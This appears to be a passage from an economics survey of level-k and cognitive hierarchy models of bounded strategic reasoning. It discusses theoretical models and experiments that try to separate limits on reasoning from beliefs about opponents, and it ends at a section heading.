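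Nielsen (2010), in *Stepwise Thinking in Strategic Games with Incomplete Information*, keeps the overconfidence of level-k models, in which a player gives probability zero to opponents at her own level or above, but interprets it as unawareness. Nielsen objects that probability zero is ambiguous, because the player may have considered such opponents and ruled them out, or may never have thought of them. Only the second possibility is a cognitive limit. In Nielsen's model, a step-0 player is unaware of the payoffs, and a player at any higher step k has beliefs about the payoffs and about opponents at steps below k. Each player is unaware of opponents at her own step or above, and takes the smaller game she can imagine for the whole game. A theorist can therefore find an equilibrium one step at a time, starting from the lowest.

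The lifted game's condition K2 also gives higher types probability zero, so it has the ambiguity Nielsen describes. In a single game, a player makes the same choices under both readings if her beliefs about lower types are the same. The readings differ when someone tells her that her opponent is a game theorist, because a player who had merely ruled out such an opponent can at least understand the news. Step types also leave out the people Halevy and colleagues were looking for, who believe their opponent reasons further than they do.

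Panov (2025), in *An Epistemic Model with Boundedly-Rational Players*, models players without belief hierarchies. Each player receives a list of statements, such as the payoffs and the fact that everyone is rational, and works out which states of affairs fit them. A level-k player considers only opponents at levels 0 to k − 1. For example, if Bob has two actions, a level-2 Ann lists four possibilities, with Bob at level 0 or 1 and choosing either action. She then crosses out those that contradict what she knows. In Panov's main example, a level-k player counts an opponent as rational only if that opponent is at level k − 1, the highest level the player can analyze. Level-0 players may do anything, as the model sets no anchor for their behaviour.

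This leads back to ordinary elimination, where a level-k player keeps the actions that survive k rounds, as in Strzalecki's cognitive rationalizability with level-k beliefs. Panov's approach has the advantage that a finite list of statements produces a finite list of possibilities, so a limited player could in principle write down everything she has to consider.

### Does the lift presuppose unlimited reasoning?

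Liu and Ziegler contrast their approach with models of bounded reasoning, including those of Kets and of Heifetz and Kets. In their own model, players' reasoning has no bound, and Liu and Ziegler describe bounded-looking behaviour as "a result, not an assumption". Players in the lifted game have common belief in rationality and in the belief restrictions, which means beliefs at infinitely many orders. One objection is that if real people stop after two or three steps because they cannot go on, the lift explains their choices by giving them abilities they lack.

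Liu and Ziegler can answer that type k never uses most of these abilities. By Proposition 1, nothing changes for type k after k rounds, so k − 1 orders of belief lead to the same choices as common belief. Assuming common belief saves the theorist from choosing a separate number of orders for each type.

The analysis also allows a hard cap on n, and the results still hold up to the cap. Under the level-k restriction KL, types up to the cap choose as before, while higher types may choose any action that survives that many rounds of ordinary elimination. Predictions for higher types are less precise because the model has no rule for what people do when they reach the limit of their reasoning. How much this matters depends on how many people are above the cap. If levels follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.5, about 93 per cent of people are at level 3 or below, and a cap of three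 rounds would not change their choices.

Common belief may also demand less of people than the infinite list suggests. In *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Kets, 2012), Ann and Bob look at each other. Each believes that they have eye contact, believes that the other believes it, and so on. All these statements are true of the same types, so a player of depth 2 who can think about the first can think about all of them. The same player may be unable to form a belief about whether Bob believes that Ann thinks some good is valuable, because this does not follow from any simpler fact. Kets shows that players of finite depth can form beliefs about a higher-order event if and only if it coincides with an event of sufficiently low order.

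This helps justify the assumption that the payoffs of the original game are common knowledge, since an experimenter can read them aloud to everyone. It does little to justify the belief restrictions, because no one announces that each player considers herself more sophisticated than her opponent, and such an announcement would probably make people doubt it.

The objection therefore matters if the lift is meant to describe how people think, but much less if we use it to derive what they choose. A theorist always has to decide which abilities to limit, and Kets also leaves some unlimited. In the finite-depth version of rationalizability, a player has a coarse view of her opponent's beliefs but can work out best replies as often as she likes, which Kets regards as mere bookkeeping.

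A restriction on beliefs is usually enough to model such players in a one-shot, simultaneous-move game with known payoffs. A type-k player makes the same choice whether she stops after k rounds because she can go no further or because she has nothing more to work out. According to Alaoui and colleagues, recent experiments also suggest that beliefs often explain level-k behaviour better than binding cognitive limits do.

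A modeller needs a real limit on players' reasoning when payoffs are private and the best action depends on high-order beliefs about them, as in the email game. The lifted game starts from payoffs that everyone knows, and capping the rounds of belief in rationality does not limit what a player believes about other people's information. The modeller also needs a real limit to predict what happens when a player learns that her opponent is more sophisticated than she thought, because without one the lifted game treats every player as able to respond.

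The same is true when players doubt each other's abilities. Suppose player 1 is of type 3 in the running game, with the anchor (D, r), and is certain that player 2 is of type 2. If player 2 completes two rounds of reasoning, he chooses c, and player 1's best reply is M. If he can manage only one round, he may choose l. Once player 1 thinks l is at least as likely as c, U is a best reply, although her own reasoning has no limit. To an observer, she looks like a type-3 player who stopped after two rounds. Neither her type nor a cap on her own reasoning can represent this doubt, because it concerns player 2's limit. To include it, a theorist has to make depth of reasoning part of what players are uncertain about, as Heifetz and Kets do.

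## Separating limits from beliefs in experiments

With the anchor (D, r), player 1 may choose M in the running game because she has a low ceiling on n (her number of rounds of reasoning) or because she has a low type k, which leads her to expect a simple opponent. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to change something such as the opponent, the prize or the order of moves, and see whether player 1's choice changes.

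Crawford and colleagues favoured beliefs as the main explanation, and Arad and Rubinstein drew a similar conclusion from the 11–20 game. Most of their subjects used no more than three steps, and they ruled out a lack of ability because each step in that game is so easy. Later experiments have found many people whose beliefs lead them to use fewer steps than they could, but also a good number who seem to have reached the limit of their ability.

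### Counting orders of rationality in a ring

Without assuming an anchor, Kneeland's *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality* (2015) estimated how many orders of reasoning people use. In the game, four players form a ring, and each player's payoff depends on their own action and the next player's, with player 1 following player 4. Player 4 has a strictly dominant action. Each subject plays all four positions in two versions of the game. The versions differ only in the order of the rows in player 4's payoff table, so player 4's dominant action has a different label in each.

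Jin (2018), in *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?*, used games of this kind. In one pair, player 4's dominant action is b in the first version and c in the second. Player 3 does best with c against b, which gives him 24, and with b against c, which gives him 36. The rest of the ring follows in the same way:

| Position | Best choice, first version | Best choice, second version | What the player has to believe |
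|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | b | c | Nothing about the others |
| **3** | c | b | Player 4 is rational |
| **2** | c | a | Player 3 is rational and believes that player 4 is |
| **1** | b | a | Player 2 is rational and believes everything in the row above |

A subject who does not think as far as player 4 faces the same problem in both versions. Kneeland assumes that she then makes the same choice in both. If she chooses correctly at positions 4 and 3 but makes the same choice in both versions at positions 2 and 1, she is rational and believes that others are, but shows no higher order of belief.

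Kneeland found that 93 per cent of subjects were rational, 71 per cent also believed that others were, 44 per cent also held second-order beliefs in rationality, and 22 per cent held third-order beliefs or higher. By subtraction, 22 per cent had exactly one order of rationality, 27 per cent had exactly two and 22 per cent had exactly three.

If we extend the lifted game to four players, these figures measure the smaller of n and k. Under the level-k restriction KL, a subject at position 1 responds to player 4's payoffs only if she is of type 4 or higher and completes at least four rounds. A type-2 player who can reason without limit and a type-6 player who stops after two rounds both respond at positions 3 and 4 but not at positions 1 and 2. The ring therefore avoids the problem of the anchor but does not separate limits on reasoning from beliefs.

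Separating limits from beliefs this way also depends on people repeating their choices when nothing relevant to them has changed, which they often fail to do. In Jin's data, 63 per cent of subjects did not match any level exactly. Allowing each subject one mistake in eight choices reduced this to 15 per cent, but it also assigned a level to about 6 per cent of simulated subjects who chose at random.

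### Letting one player see the others' choices

Jin separated the two explanations by changing the order of moves. In one set of games, players 1, 2 and 4 choose first, and player 3 chooses after seeing their choices. Consider a subject who got positions 4 and 3 right in the simultaneous games but not position 2. At position 2 she must still work out player 4's best reply, then player 3's, then her own. But she no longer needs to believe that player 3 believes player 4 is rational, because player 3 can see player 4's choice. If she now chooses correctly, she already had the ability but had doubted player 3. If she still fails, Jin concludes that she cannot carry out the third step.

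The subjects were 184 Berkeley undergraduates, each of whom made 24 choices without feedback, and Jin could classify 179 of them. In the simultaneous games, 50 behaved as level 2 and 39 as level 3. Jin then reclassified everyone using the sequential games as well:

| Behaviour in the simultaneous games | Limited by ability | Limited by belief | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 2 (50 people)** | 21 | 21 | 8 |
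| **Level 3 (39 people)** | 20 | 15 | 4 |

Jin's abstract says that more than half of these people had reached the limit of their ability. This holds for the 77 who fell into one of the two groups, since 41 of them (53 per cent) were limited by ability. Those 41 are 46 per cent of all 89.

The raw choices support the same conclusion. On average, 55 per cent of subjects chose correctly at position 2 in the simultaneous games, and 68 per cent did when player 3 moved last. If only beliefs mattered, the second figure should have matched the rate of just under 79 per cent at position 3 in the simultaneous games, because that position requires the same beliefs but one less step of calculation. Removing the need for one order of belief therefore closed a little more than half of the gap between 55 and 79 per cent, although the payoffs also differed between the two sets of games.

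Jin also gave everyone the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Among level-2 subjects, those limited by belief did much better than those limited by ability, even though the two groups had behaved identically in the simultaneous games. At level 3 and above, scores did not distinguish the groups.

In the lifted game, subjects limited by ability have a ceiling on n, while those limited by belief have a low k but could complete more rounds. The match is not exact, because Jin counts the best replies a person works out and n counts rounds of belief in rationality. When player 3 moves last, for example, the player at position 2 has to work out three best replies but needs only two rounds of elimination. Jin also warns that people may find it easier to reason about players who move in sequence, so some subjects classified as limited by belief may have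 been at the limit of their ability in the simultaneous games.

The more able level-3 subjects showed little sign of doubting their opponents' abilities, a doubt that a cap on a player's own reasoning cannot represent. They behaved the same way whether or not the right choice required an opponent who could reason three steps. But Jin estimates that, with only 39 level-3 subjects, the test would reliably detect such doubt only if at least a quarter of them had it.

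Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland used Kneeland's data to draw a different distinction, between how far a person reasons about others at all and how far she reasons about their rationality. A subject can have a theory about what her opponent will do without thinking that he is rational. For example, if she changes her choice at position 3 when player 4's payoffs change, she must have considered those payoffs, even if she does not choose the best reply to his dominant action. Friedenberg and colleagues estimated a bound on each kind of reasoning, and Jin reports that the bound on reasoning about rationality was strictly lower for 47 per cent of subjects.

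The number of orders of rationality understates how far a subject thinks if she expects irrational play that changes with the payoffs. In the lifted game, every type except type 0 is rational, so she has to assign probability to type 0. A uniform anchor does not describe her beliefs, because it stays the same when the payoffs change. She needs an anchor that depends on player 4's payoffs, and the theorist has to specify how, because the lifted game does not.

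### Changing the opponent

An experimenter can also keep the game the same but tell people they face a more sophisticated opponent. Only a player who has not reached her limit can respond by taking more steps of reasoning. Agranov, Potamites, Schotter and Tergiman (2012), in *Beliefs and Endogenous Cognitive Levels*, had people play a beauty contest against each other, graduate students from New York University's economics department, or players who chose at random. The average number of steps people used changed with the opponent.

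So at least some people had not been at their limit, but an average cannot show how many. The results for individuals are more mixed. According to Jin, Gill and Prowse found in repeated beauty contests that subjects with higher cognitive ability responded to how able their opponents were, while those with lower ability did not. We would expect this pattern if some players were at their limit and others were not. Descriptions such as "graduate student" are also ambiguous, since one subject may expect a graduate student to choose the equilibrium and another may expect only one more step of reasoning.

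Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, used computer players to control subjects' beliefs about their opponents more tightly. They told subjects that the computers aimed to earn as much as possible, believed that every participant did too, and believed that every participant believed this about the computers. The subjects, nearly 300 students at National Taiwan University, played Kneeland's ring games and a two-person guessing game. In the guessing game, each player picks a whole number from 1 to 100 and earns more the closer it is to a fixed fraction of the other player's number, so repeatedly eliminating dominated choices leads to 1. In a second treatment, the subjects played against choices that other students had made when facing the computers.

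Against the computers, the share of equilibrium choices was 10 to 15 percentage points higher at the three ring positions that require reasoning about others, and the share of people who guessed 1 in the guessing games was 13 to 16 points higher. Among people who guessed anything else, the distribution of guesses barely differed between the two treatments. Most people who changed their play against the computers seem to have gone all the way to the equilibrium, as people with no practical limit on their reasoning would once they no longer expected a simple opponent.

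In the lifted game, the computers fix the belief restriction. A subject who trusts the instructions is certain that her opponent is not of type 0 and will complete the elimination, so a non-equilibrium choice points to a low n. But the instructions also spell out a chain of beliefs that some subjects might not have thought of themselves, so they may have taught subjects to reason further as well as changing their expectations. Subjects may also have avoided the equilibrium for reasons unrelated to depth. At position 1, 38 per cent chose, in both versions of the ring, the action with the highest guaranteed payoff, even though the computers' choices were predictable.

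### Does a person's level carry over to other games?

In *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (2015), Georganas, Healy and Weber tested whether people show the same level in two families of games: undercutting games and two-person guessing games. They distinguish a player's capacity in a game, the most steps of reasoning she could take, from her level, which cannot exceed her capacity and also depends on whom she thinks she is facing. Levels were mostly consistent within one family but not across the two. None of the several cognitive tests they gave predicted levels well.

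Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) found that the choice of game can distort the order of rationality that an experimenter identifies, and they designed a new class of games, e-ring games, to avoid this. According to Chen and colleagues, the correlation between their subjects' levels in ring games and in beauty contests was only 0.10.

Chen and colleagues suspected that beliefs about opponents caused this instability. When their subjects faced computers, 38 per cent had the same level in the ring games as in the guessing games, 6 percentage points more than in simulations in which each person's levels in the two games were unrelated. When subjects faced human choices, the data did not differ significantly from such simulations. In pairs of subjects facing computers, the one with the higher level in one game was more than three times as likely to have the higher level in the other game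 as to have the lower one.

Chen and colleagues call people's levels of reasoning against computers "remarkably stable", which seems too strong when 62 per cent of people changed level. The comparison of pairs is better evidence. It suggests that some people are consistently better than others at reasoning about games, but that the number of steps a person reasons does not carry over from one game to another.

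In the lifted game, k describes whom a player thinks she is facing. Her expectations may differ from game to game, so the lifted game gives no reason to expect a stable k. A ceiling on n seems more likely to carry over from one game to another if it reflects general ability, but the same person may find one game harder to think about than another, or less worth the effort.

### Weighing the cost of thought against its benefit

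Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, model a player who decides how far to reason. Starting from an anchor, each step finds the best reply to the opponent's previous step. Step k costs her c(k) in mental effort and has a value v(k), which depends only on the payoffs of the game. She continues as long as the next step is worth its cost. Her bound is therefore the first k for which

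c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k + 1) > v(k + 1).

A player weighs each step of reasoning on its own, because she cannot know what she would learn from later steps. If the fourth step takes too much effort, she stops, even if it would have revealed a pattern that made every later step easy.

A player may play at a level below her bound, because her choice also depends on her estimate of her opponent's bound, which she infers from his costs of reasoning. She can attribute to him at most one step fewer than her own bound, since she has not worked out what he would do beyond that. She therefore plays one level above his estimated bound, or at her own bound if that is lower.

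Suppose that each step is worth 5 to both players, and that the costs are as follows:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Her cost** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| **His cost, as she sees it** | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

A player whose bound is 3 plays at level 2 if she thinks her opponent's bound is 1. If only her stakes rise, so that each step is worth 8 to her, her bound rises to 4, but she still plays at level 2 because his stakes haven't changed. If the stakes rise for both, she raises her estimate of his bound to 2 and plays at level 3. If she thinks he is better at the game than she is, she plays at her own bound, so her choice changes when her stakes rise but not when his do.

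An experimenter can therefore vary the prize and the opponent separately. Alaoui and Penta did so with 120 undergraduates at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, using a version of the 11–20 game in which two players who ask for the same number each get 10 extra tokens. This makes 11 the best reply to 11, so the chain of best replies ends there instead of starting again at 20. The bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other player was 20 tokens in some rounds and 80 in others.

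Half of the subjects knew whether they and their opponents studied mathematics and sciences or humanities. The others took a test of logic and strategy, and each learned only whether their score was high or low. Alaoui and Penta expected everyone to regard the science students and high scorers as more sophisticated. Subjects played against someone from their own group and against someone from the other group. In a third treatment, they played against a number that a member of the other group had chosen when playing against someone from their own group. This meant that a science student, for example, did not have to consider how a humanities student would respond to a science student.

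The table gives the average number that people asked for. A lower number means more steps from 20:

| Opponent | Science or high score, bonus 20 | Science or high score, bonus 80 | Humanities or low score, bonus 20 | Humanities or low score, bonus 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own group** | 17.3 | 16.8 | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| **Other group** | 17.7 | 17.1 | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| **Other group, playing among themselves** | 18.0 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 15.5 |

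The larger bonus reduced the numbers by a statistically significant amount in every comparison. With the smaller bonus, the science students and high scorers took fewer steps against the other group, as the model predicts. This difference was clear when the other group had played among themselves and marginal otherwise. It disappeared with the larger bonus. The humanities students and low scorers responded to the bonus but not to the opponent, as we would expect from people who play at their own bound.

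The group labelled less sophisticated also asked for lower numbers than the group labelled more sophisticated in every treatment. If these numbers measured only ability, the labels would be the wrong way round. In the model, the numbers also depend on what people believe about their opponents, and the science students and high scorers may have expected less sophisticated reasoning from everyone.

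The effect of the bonus is harder to interpret than the effect of the opponent, because a larger bonus can change a person's best reply without making her think any further. Suppose she believes her opponent will ask for 20 with probability 0.35, 19 with probability 0.45 and 18 with probability 0.2. With a bonus of 20, asking for 19 gives her an expected 30.5 tokens and asking for 18 gives her 29. With a bonus of 80, asking for 19 gives her 51.5 and asking for 18 gives her 56, so she switches from 19 to 18 although her beliefs have not changed.

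Alaoui and Penta also applied the model to experiments by Goeree and Holt, who changed one payoff in well-known games and found that behaviour changed where equilibrium theory predicted no change. After adding assumptions about anchors and the value of reasoning, Alaoui and Penta had only to estimate the share of less sophisticated players. They set it at 0.32 to fit one version of matching pennies and used it to predict behaviour in the other games. In another version of matching pennies, the model predicted that 100 per cent of row players would choose the bottom row, and 98 per cent did. In a coordination game, it predicted that 34 per cent of pairs would reach the efficient outcome, and 32 per cent did. This suggests that incentives explain some of the variation in levels between games, though the fit also depends on the extra assumptions.

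If Alaoui and Penta are right, a person's ceiling on n in the lifted game is not fixed, so an estimate from a game with small stakes may not apply when the stakes are higher. Their model also allows a player to think her opponent is more sophisticated than she is, which K2 rules out, but she still behaves as if he were one step below her.

In later work, Alaoui, Janezic and Penta made reasoning easier by explaining the game to their subjects. If a subject's level rises after the tutorial while her opponent stays the same, her own limit had been holding her back. If her level does not change, her beliefs about the opponent were the more likely reason. Chen and colleagues report that explaining the equilibrium did move subjects to higher levels, which indicates that some had been at their limit. The method does not show the limit of subjects whose beliefs held them back, and explaining the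 equilibrium may also lead subjects to expect others to play it.

### When a rational opponent is hard to predict

All of these designs assume that a player can predict what her opponent will do, even if she underrates him. Halevy and colleagues looked for people who believe that their opponent is rational but cannot tell which rational choice he will make. Someone facing a player she considers more sophisticated than herself might be in this position. They compared two games. In the first, player 2 should always choose A, because it gives him the most in every row:

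| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | her 0, his 6 | her 12, his 3 | her 11, his 4 |
| **b** | her 5, his 15 | her 13, his 8 | her 0, his 13 |
| **c** | her 12, his 10 | her 8, his 9 | her 0, his 9 |

If player 1 believes that he is rational, she chooses c and expects exactly 12. In the second game, player 2 has no dominant action:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | her 0, his 12 | her 12, his 14 | her 13, his 12 | her 11, his 8 |
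| **b** | her 4, his 0 | her 14, his 0 | her 0, his 16 | her 6, his 4 |
| **c** | her 10, his 16 | her 0, his 5 | her 11, his 0 | her 12, his 0 |
| **d** | her 13, his 7 | her 8, his 11 | her 6, his 10 | her 0, his 12 |

A player 2 who looks only at his own payoffs chooses C, which has both his highest single payoff and his highest average payoff. If the reasoning starts from that choice, player 2 chooses B or C at every higher level. Player 1 can then expect 12 or 13 from a, or 14 from b if she is sure that player 2 will choose B. The second game is therefore worth more than 12 to her, and a player who reasons level by level should prefer it to the first.

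If player 1 knows only that player 2 is rational, she can't rule out any of his four actions, because each is a best reply to one of hers. If she thinks all four are equally likely, her best choice is a, which gives her an average payoff of 9. She would rather play the first game, where she can predict his action from his rationality alone.

Halevy and colleagues ran the experiment online with 235 students at the University of Toronto in April 2020. The students chose actions in both games, once against an undergraduate and once against a PhD student in economics. They then chose repeatedly between playing each game and receiving a sure amount from $8 to $14, which revealed how much they valued each game. The main analysis covers the 343 cases in which a student chose c in the first game and so seemed to reason about the opponent.

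In 189 of these cases, or 55 per cent, students valued the first game at least as highly as the second. Among the 197 cases in which they valued the first game at 12 to 12.25, and so seemed confident that the opponent was rational, the share was 64 per cent. The share was between 48 and 54 per cent when Halevy and colleagues used two other small games to check whether people just liked smaller games or games with a simple equilibrium. The sure amounts rose in steps of 25 cents, so some people who slightly preferred the second game may have appeared indifferent, but this could explain at most 29 of the 189 cases.

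This result contradicts the usual level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, but it need not contradict K2. Under KL, a player of type 3 or higher who has completed only two rounds of reasoning still has all the 2-rationalizable actions of the original game, and can expect any rational choice from her opponent. She may prefer the first game even if she thinks he is less sophisticated than she is, because she has not finished working out what he would do. The experiment therefore tests K2 together with an implicit assumption of the classic models, that a player of level k completes at least k rounds of reasoning.

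An unusual anchor can also produce the result. Suppose level-0 player 1 chooses c in the second game and level-0 player 2 chooses B. Player 2's type 1 then replies with A. If player 1 is type 2 and thinks player 2 is equally likely to be type 0 or type 1, she can get at most 10.5 on average, by choosing d. She prefers the first game if she expects both types to choose A there. Halevy and colleagues allow for several kinds of naive behaviour, but not this one.

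The comparison between opponents gives little support to the idea that people worried about facing someone cleverer. Halevy and colleagues could classify the behaviour of 144 students against both an undergraduate and a PhD student in economics. Eighty valued the first game at least as highly as the second against the undergraduate, and 75 did against the PhD student. About 72 per cent behaved the same way against both. If fear of a superior opponent were the main cause, more students should have valued the first game at least as highly against the PhD student. The students may have thought economists easier to predict, or the difficulty may have come more from the game than from the opponent.

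### Asking people what they believe

Experimenters can also ask people what they expect their opponents to do. Gill and Rosokha (2026) did this in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, using a prisoner's dilemma with a 75 per cent chance of another round after each one. If the game had only one round, defecting would be best, so every level from 1 upwards would make the same choice. Gill and Rosokha therefore define levels over plans for the whole game. Each of 394 students at Purdue University played 25 games. At the start of each game, they chose one of ten plans, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move. In the first and last games, they also reported how likely they thought others were to choose each plan.

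A level-0 player picks a plan at random, a level-1 player best responds to level 0, and a level-2 player best responds to level 1. Two students may both always defect, one because she thinks others choose at random and the other because she expects them to defect too. An experimenter can tell them apart by their stated beliefs but not by their choices alone.

When Gill and Rosokha assigned students to levels, they allowed the amount of error that put the most students into exactly one level. Allowing too little would leave few students fitting either level, while allowing too much would let the same student fit both. A substantial share of students fitted level 1 or level 2. Students with higher scores on a test of abstract reasoning were more likely to be at level 2 than at level 1, and more students were at level 2 in the last game than in the first.

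Stated beliefs are direct evidence about the belief restriction, which researchers have to infer in the other designs. They are much weaker evidence about n. A student who reports that all ten plans are equally likely may have thought about the others and decided they are unpredictable, or she may never have tried to work out what they would do. The link with test scores fits both explanations, since a student who reasons well may also form different beliefs because she can work out what a level-1 player would do.

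People also do not always act on the beliefs they report. Jin's review of earlier experiments mentions one by Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker in which most choices were one step below what people's stated beliefs implied. A subject who expects a level-1 opponent should choose as level 2, but subjects typically chose as level 1. Inferring k from beliefs would then give the same person a different type than inferring it from choices.

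## Testing how far predictions depend on the anchor and the beliefs

Experimenters can ask people what they expect from their opponents, but level 0 may not exist, so a modeller often has to guess the anchor. To see how much the guess matters, she can solve the model for every possible anchor and collect all the actions that at least one anchor allows. If an action is not in this collection, the model's other assumptions are enough to rule it out. Liu and Ziegler compare this to an outside observer who accepts those assumptions but does not know the anchor. If the model also includes a distribution of levels, the observer can vary that too.

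### Weak restrictions exclude only dominated actions

Suppose players satisfy only K1 and K2, meaning that they expect level 0 to follow the anchor and consider only opponents below their own level. Liu and Ziegler show in Proposition 3 that for every type from 1 upwards, the actions possible under some anchor are then exactly those that are not strictly dominated in the original game.

To prove it, take any undominated action and let the anchor be a conjecture about the opponent to which that action is a best reply. Type 1 is certain that her opponent is type 0 and will play the anchor, so she can choose the action after one round. By Proposition 1, more rounds don't change her options, and by Proposition 2, every higher type keeps whatever type 1 keeps. Conversely, types above 0 choose only best replies, and a strictly dominated action is never a best reply.

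In the running game, the test therefore excludes only r at every level, leaving U, M and D for player 1 and l and c for player 2. With the uniform anchor, K1 and K2 also exclude D and c, but only because of the anchor.

In the July 2025 version of their paper, Liu and Ziegler call the result essentially an impossibility result for experimentalists. For each undominated action, a single anchor makes it available at every level. An experimenter who sees player 1 choose D therefore learns nothing about her level without assuming more about the anchor or her beliefs. The result covers only one choice at a time, however, because the anchor may differ from action to action. An experimenter who assumes that the same kind of anchor applies in several games can still use the pattern of choices across them.

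### Exact level-k beliefs can exclude more

Under the stronger restriction KL, type k is certain that she faces type k − 1. Her final choices are then those of the level-k model, which survive k rounds of elimination for any anchor. Every action the test leaves at level k is therefore k-rationalizable.

In some games it leaves all of them. In the running game, player 1 can choose U or M at levels 2 and 3, and only U from level 4 on, as in ordinary elimination. The undercutting game with numbers from 1 to 10 also matches ordinary elimination. A single anchor of 5 excludes the number 8 at every level above 0, but an anchor of 10 makes 8 the level-2 choice.

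Liu and Ziegler use this game to show that some k-rationalizable actions can be missing under every anchor:

| | l | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | her 6, his 3 | her 0, his 6 | her 0, his 0 |
| **M** | her 0, his 3 | her 6, his 0 | her 0, his 6 |
| **D** | her 4, his 0 | her 4, his 6 | her 4, his 6 |

Elimination removes nothing here, because every action is a best reply to some belief. Player 1's best reply to l is U, to c is M and to r is D. Player 2's best reply to U is c and his best reply to M is r. His action l is a best reply only if he thinks U and M are equally likely and D is impossible, in which case all three of his actions have an expected payoff of 3.

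A level-2 player 2 expects a choice that player 1 could make at level 1, so he can hold that belief only if U and M are both best replies to the same anchor. U pays her six times the probability of l, and M pays six times the probability of c. If the two payoffs are equal, neither probability can be above one half, so each action pays at most 3. D always pays 4. No anchor makes U and M best replies together, so l is never a level-2 choice:

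| Anchor for player 2 | Player 1's choices at level 1 | Player 2's choices at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **l more likely than 2/3** | U | c |
| **l exactly 2/3** | U, D | c, r |
| **l and c both below 2/3** | D | c, r |
| **c exactly 2/3** | M, D | c, r |
| **c more likely than 2/3** | M | r |

Under ordinary elimination, l survives because U and M both survive, even though player 1 needs a different conjecture to justify each. In the level-k model, the same anchor has to justify both.

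Whether l is excluded depends on whether the level is odd or even. Suppose the anchor has player 1 choose U and M with equal probability. A level-1 player 2 can then choose any of his actions, so a level-2 player 1 can justify any of hers. A level-3 player 2 can therefore expect U and M with equal probability again and choose l, and the same reasoning makes l available at every odd level. Player 2 never chooses l at an even level. Since he does not choose it at level 2, player 1 has no reason to choose U at level 3, so player 2 has no reason to choose l at level 4, and so on.

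Under K1 and K2 alone, a type-2 player 2 can still choose l, because he may be certain that he faces a type 0 who chooses U and M with equal probability. KL rules out l at level 2 by requiring him to be certain that his opponent is not type 0.

In the revised paper by Brandenburger and colleagues, a game with four actions for each player has a more lasting gap. Elimination removes nothing, but some actions never appear at any level above 1 in the level-k model, whatever the anchor. In their December 2026 note, Liu and Ziegler prove that no game of that size, or smaller, has such a gap if players above level 1 may expect any mixture of the lower levels except level 0. Their nine-action game does:

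| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **e** | her −1, his 4 | her −1, his 0 | her 2, his 3 | her 3, his 0 |
| **f** | her −1, his 4 | her −1, his 0 | her 3, his 0 | her 2, his 3 |
| **x** | her 0, his 0 | her 0, his 4 | her 4, his 3 | her 0, his 0 |
| **y** | her 0, his 0 | her 0, his 4 | her 0, his 0 | her 4, his 3 |
| **h** | her 2, his 4 | her 2, his 0 | her 2, his 0 | her 2, his 0 |

Player 1 has a reason to choose e or f only if she thinks c and d are both possible. Player 2 chooses c only if he thinks e and x are both possible, and d only if he thinks f and y are both possible. But c and d are never both best replies to the same conjecture. When their expected payoffs are equal, each gives at most 1.5, while at least one of a and b always gives at least 2.

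Level 1 of player 2 therefore lacks c or d, or both. Suppose it lacks d. Without d, player 1 chooses only x or h at level 2. For d to appear later, player 2 would have to expect both f and y. Level 1 of player 1 cannot include both, because they are also never best replies to the same conjecture, and no higher level contains either. So d never appears, and e and f never appear above level 1. By the symmetry of the game, the same argument applies if c is missing.

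Ties do not cause this gap, because every action in the game is the only best reply to some conjecture. In the smaller game, l was a best reply only in a three-way tie. The classic level-k model also excludes e and f above level 1, because it allows fewer conjectures.

The bound on level-k choices extends to games in which players have private information. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) shows that, for every anchor, the choices at each level are consistent with interim correlated rationalizability at the matching depth, and that they are rationalizable at high enough levels. The paper also studies a solution concept that needs no anchor and allows some actions that are not rationalizable. Level-k players at high enough levels never choose those actions, whatever the anchor.

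### Cognitive hierarchies and the weight on level 0

For the cognitive hierarchy model, Liu and Ziegler vary both the anchor and the distribution of levels. In most games, the model then allows every undominated action at every level, as under K1 and K2. They call a game generic if each action that is a best reply to some conjecture is the only best reply to at least one conjecture.

Suppose action a is the only best reply to some conjecture. In a finite game, a remains the only best reply after a small enough change to that conjecture. Now let the conjecture be the anchor, and choose a distribution in which almost everyone is at level 0. Every higher type assigns level 0 a probability at least equal to its share of the population, so they all expect play very close to the anchor and choose a, whatever they expect from the other levels.

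In the game with five and four actions, player 1's predicted choice depends on how much weight players give to level 0. Suppose the anchor has player 2 choose c with probability 0.4 and d with probability 0.6. Then e gives player 1 an expected payoff of 2.6, and the next best actions, f and y, give 2.4. If more than five sixths of the population is at level 0, player 1 is sure to choose e at every level. In the level-k model, where players from level 2 on give level 0 no weight, she never chooses e above level 1.

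Liu and Ziegler's exception is a game with an action that is a best reply only in a tie:

| | l | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | her 3, his 2 | her 0, his 0 | her 0, his 1 |
| **M** | her 0, his 0 | her 3, his 2 | her 0, his 1 |
| **D** | her 9, his 2 | her 9, his 2 | her 9, his 0 |

Player 2 has a reason to choose r only if he thinks U and M are equally likely and D is impossible. With that anchor, r is a level-1 choice. But player 1 chooses D at every level above 0, and a type-2 player 2 gives some weight w to facing level 1. His expected payoff is 1 + w from l and 1 − w from r. Any positive w makes l better, so r disappears from level 2 on for every anchor and distribution. It remains possible under K1 and K2, because they allow a type-2 player to be certain of facing type 0.

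The general result relies on distributions that hardly anyone would defend as estimates. If the levels follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.5, and only the anchor is unknown, the model rules out more actions. In the running game, D is a best reply only if player 1 gives r a probability of at least one half. Only level 0 chooses r, and player 1 gives level 0 a probability of 0.40 at level 2 and less at higher levels. So above level 1 she never chooses D, whatever the anchor, although she may still choose U or M. Evidence about the spread of levels can therefore partly make up for missing evidence about level 0.

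### Small changes in high-order beliefs

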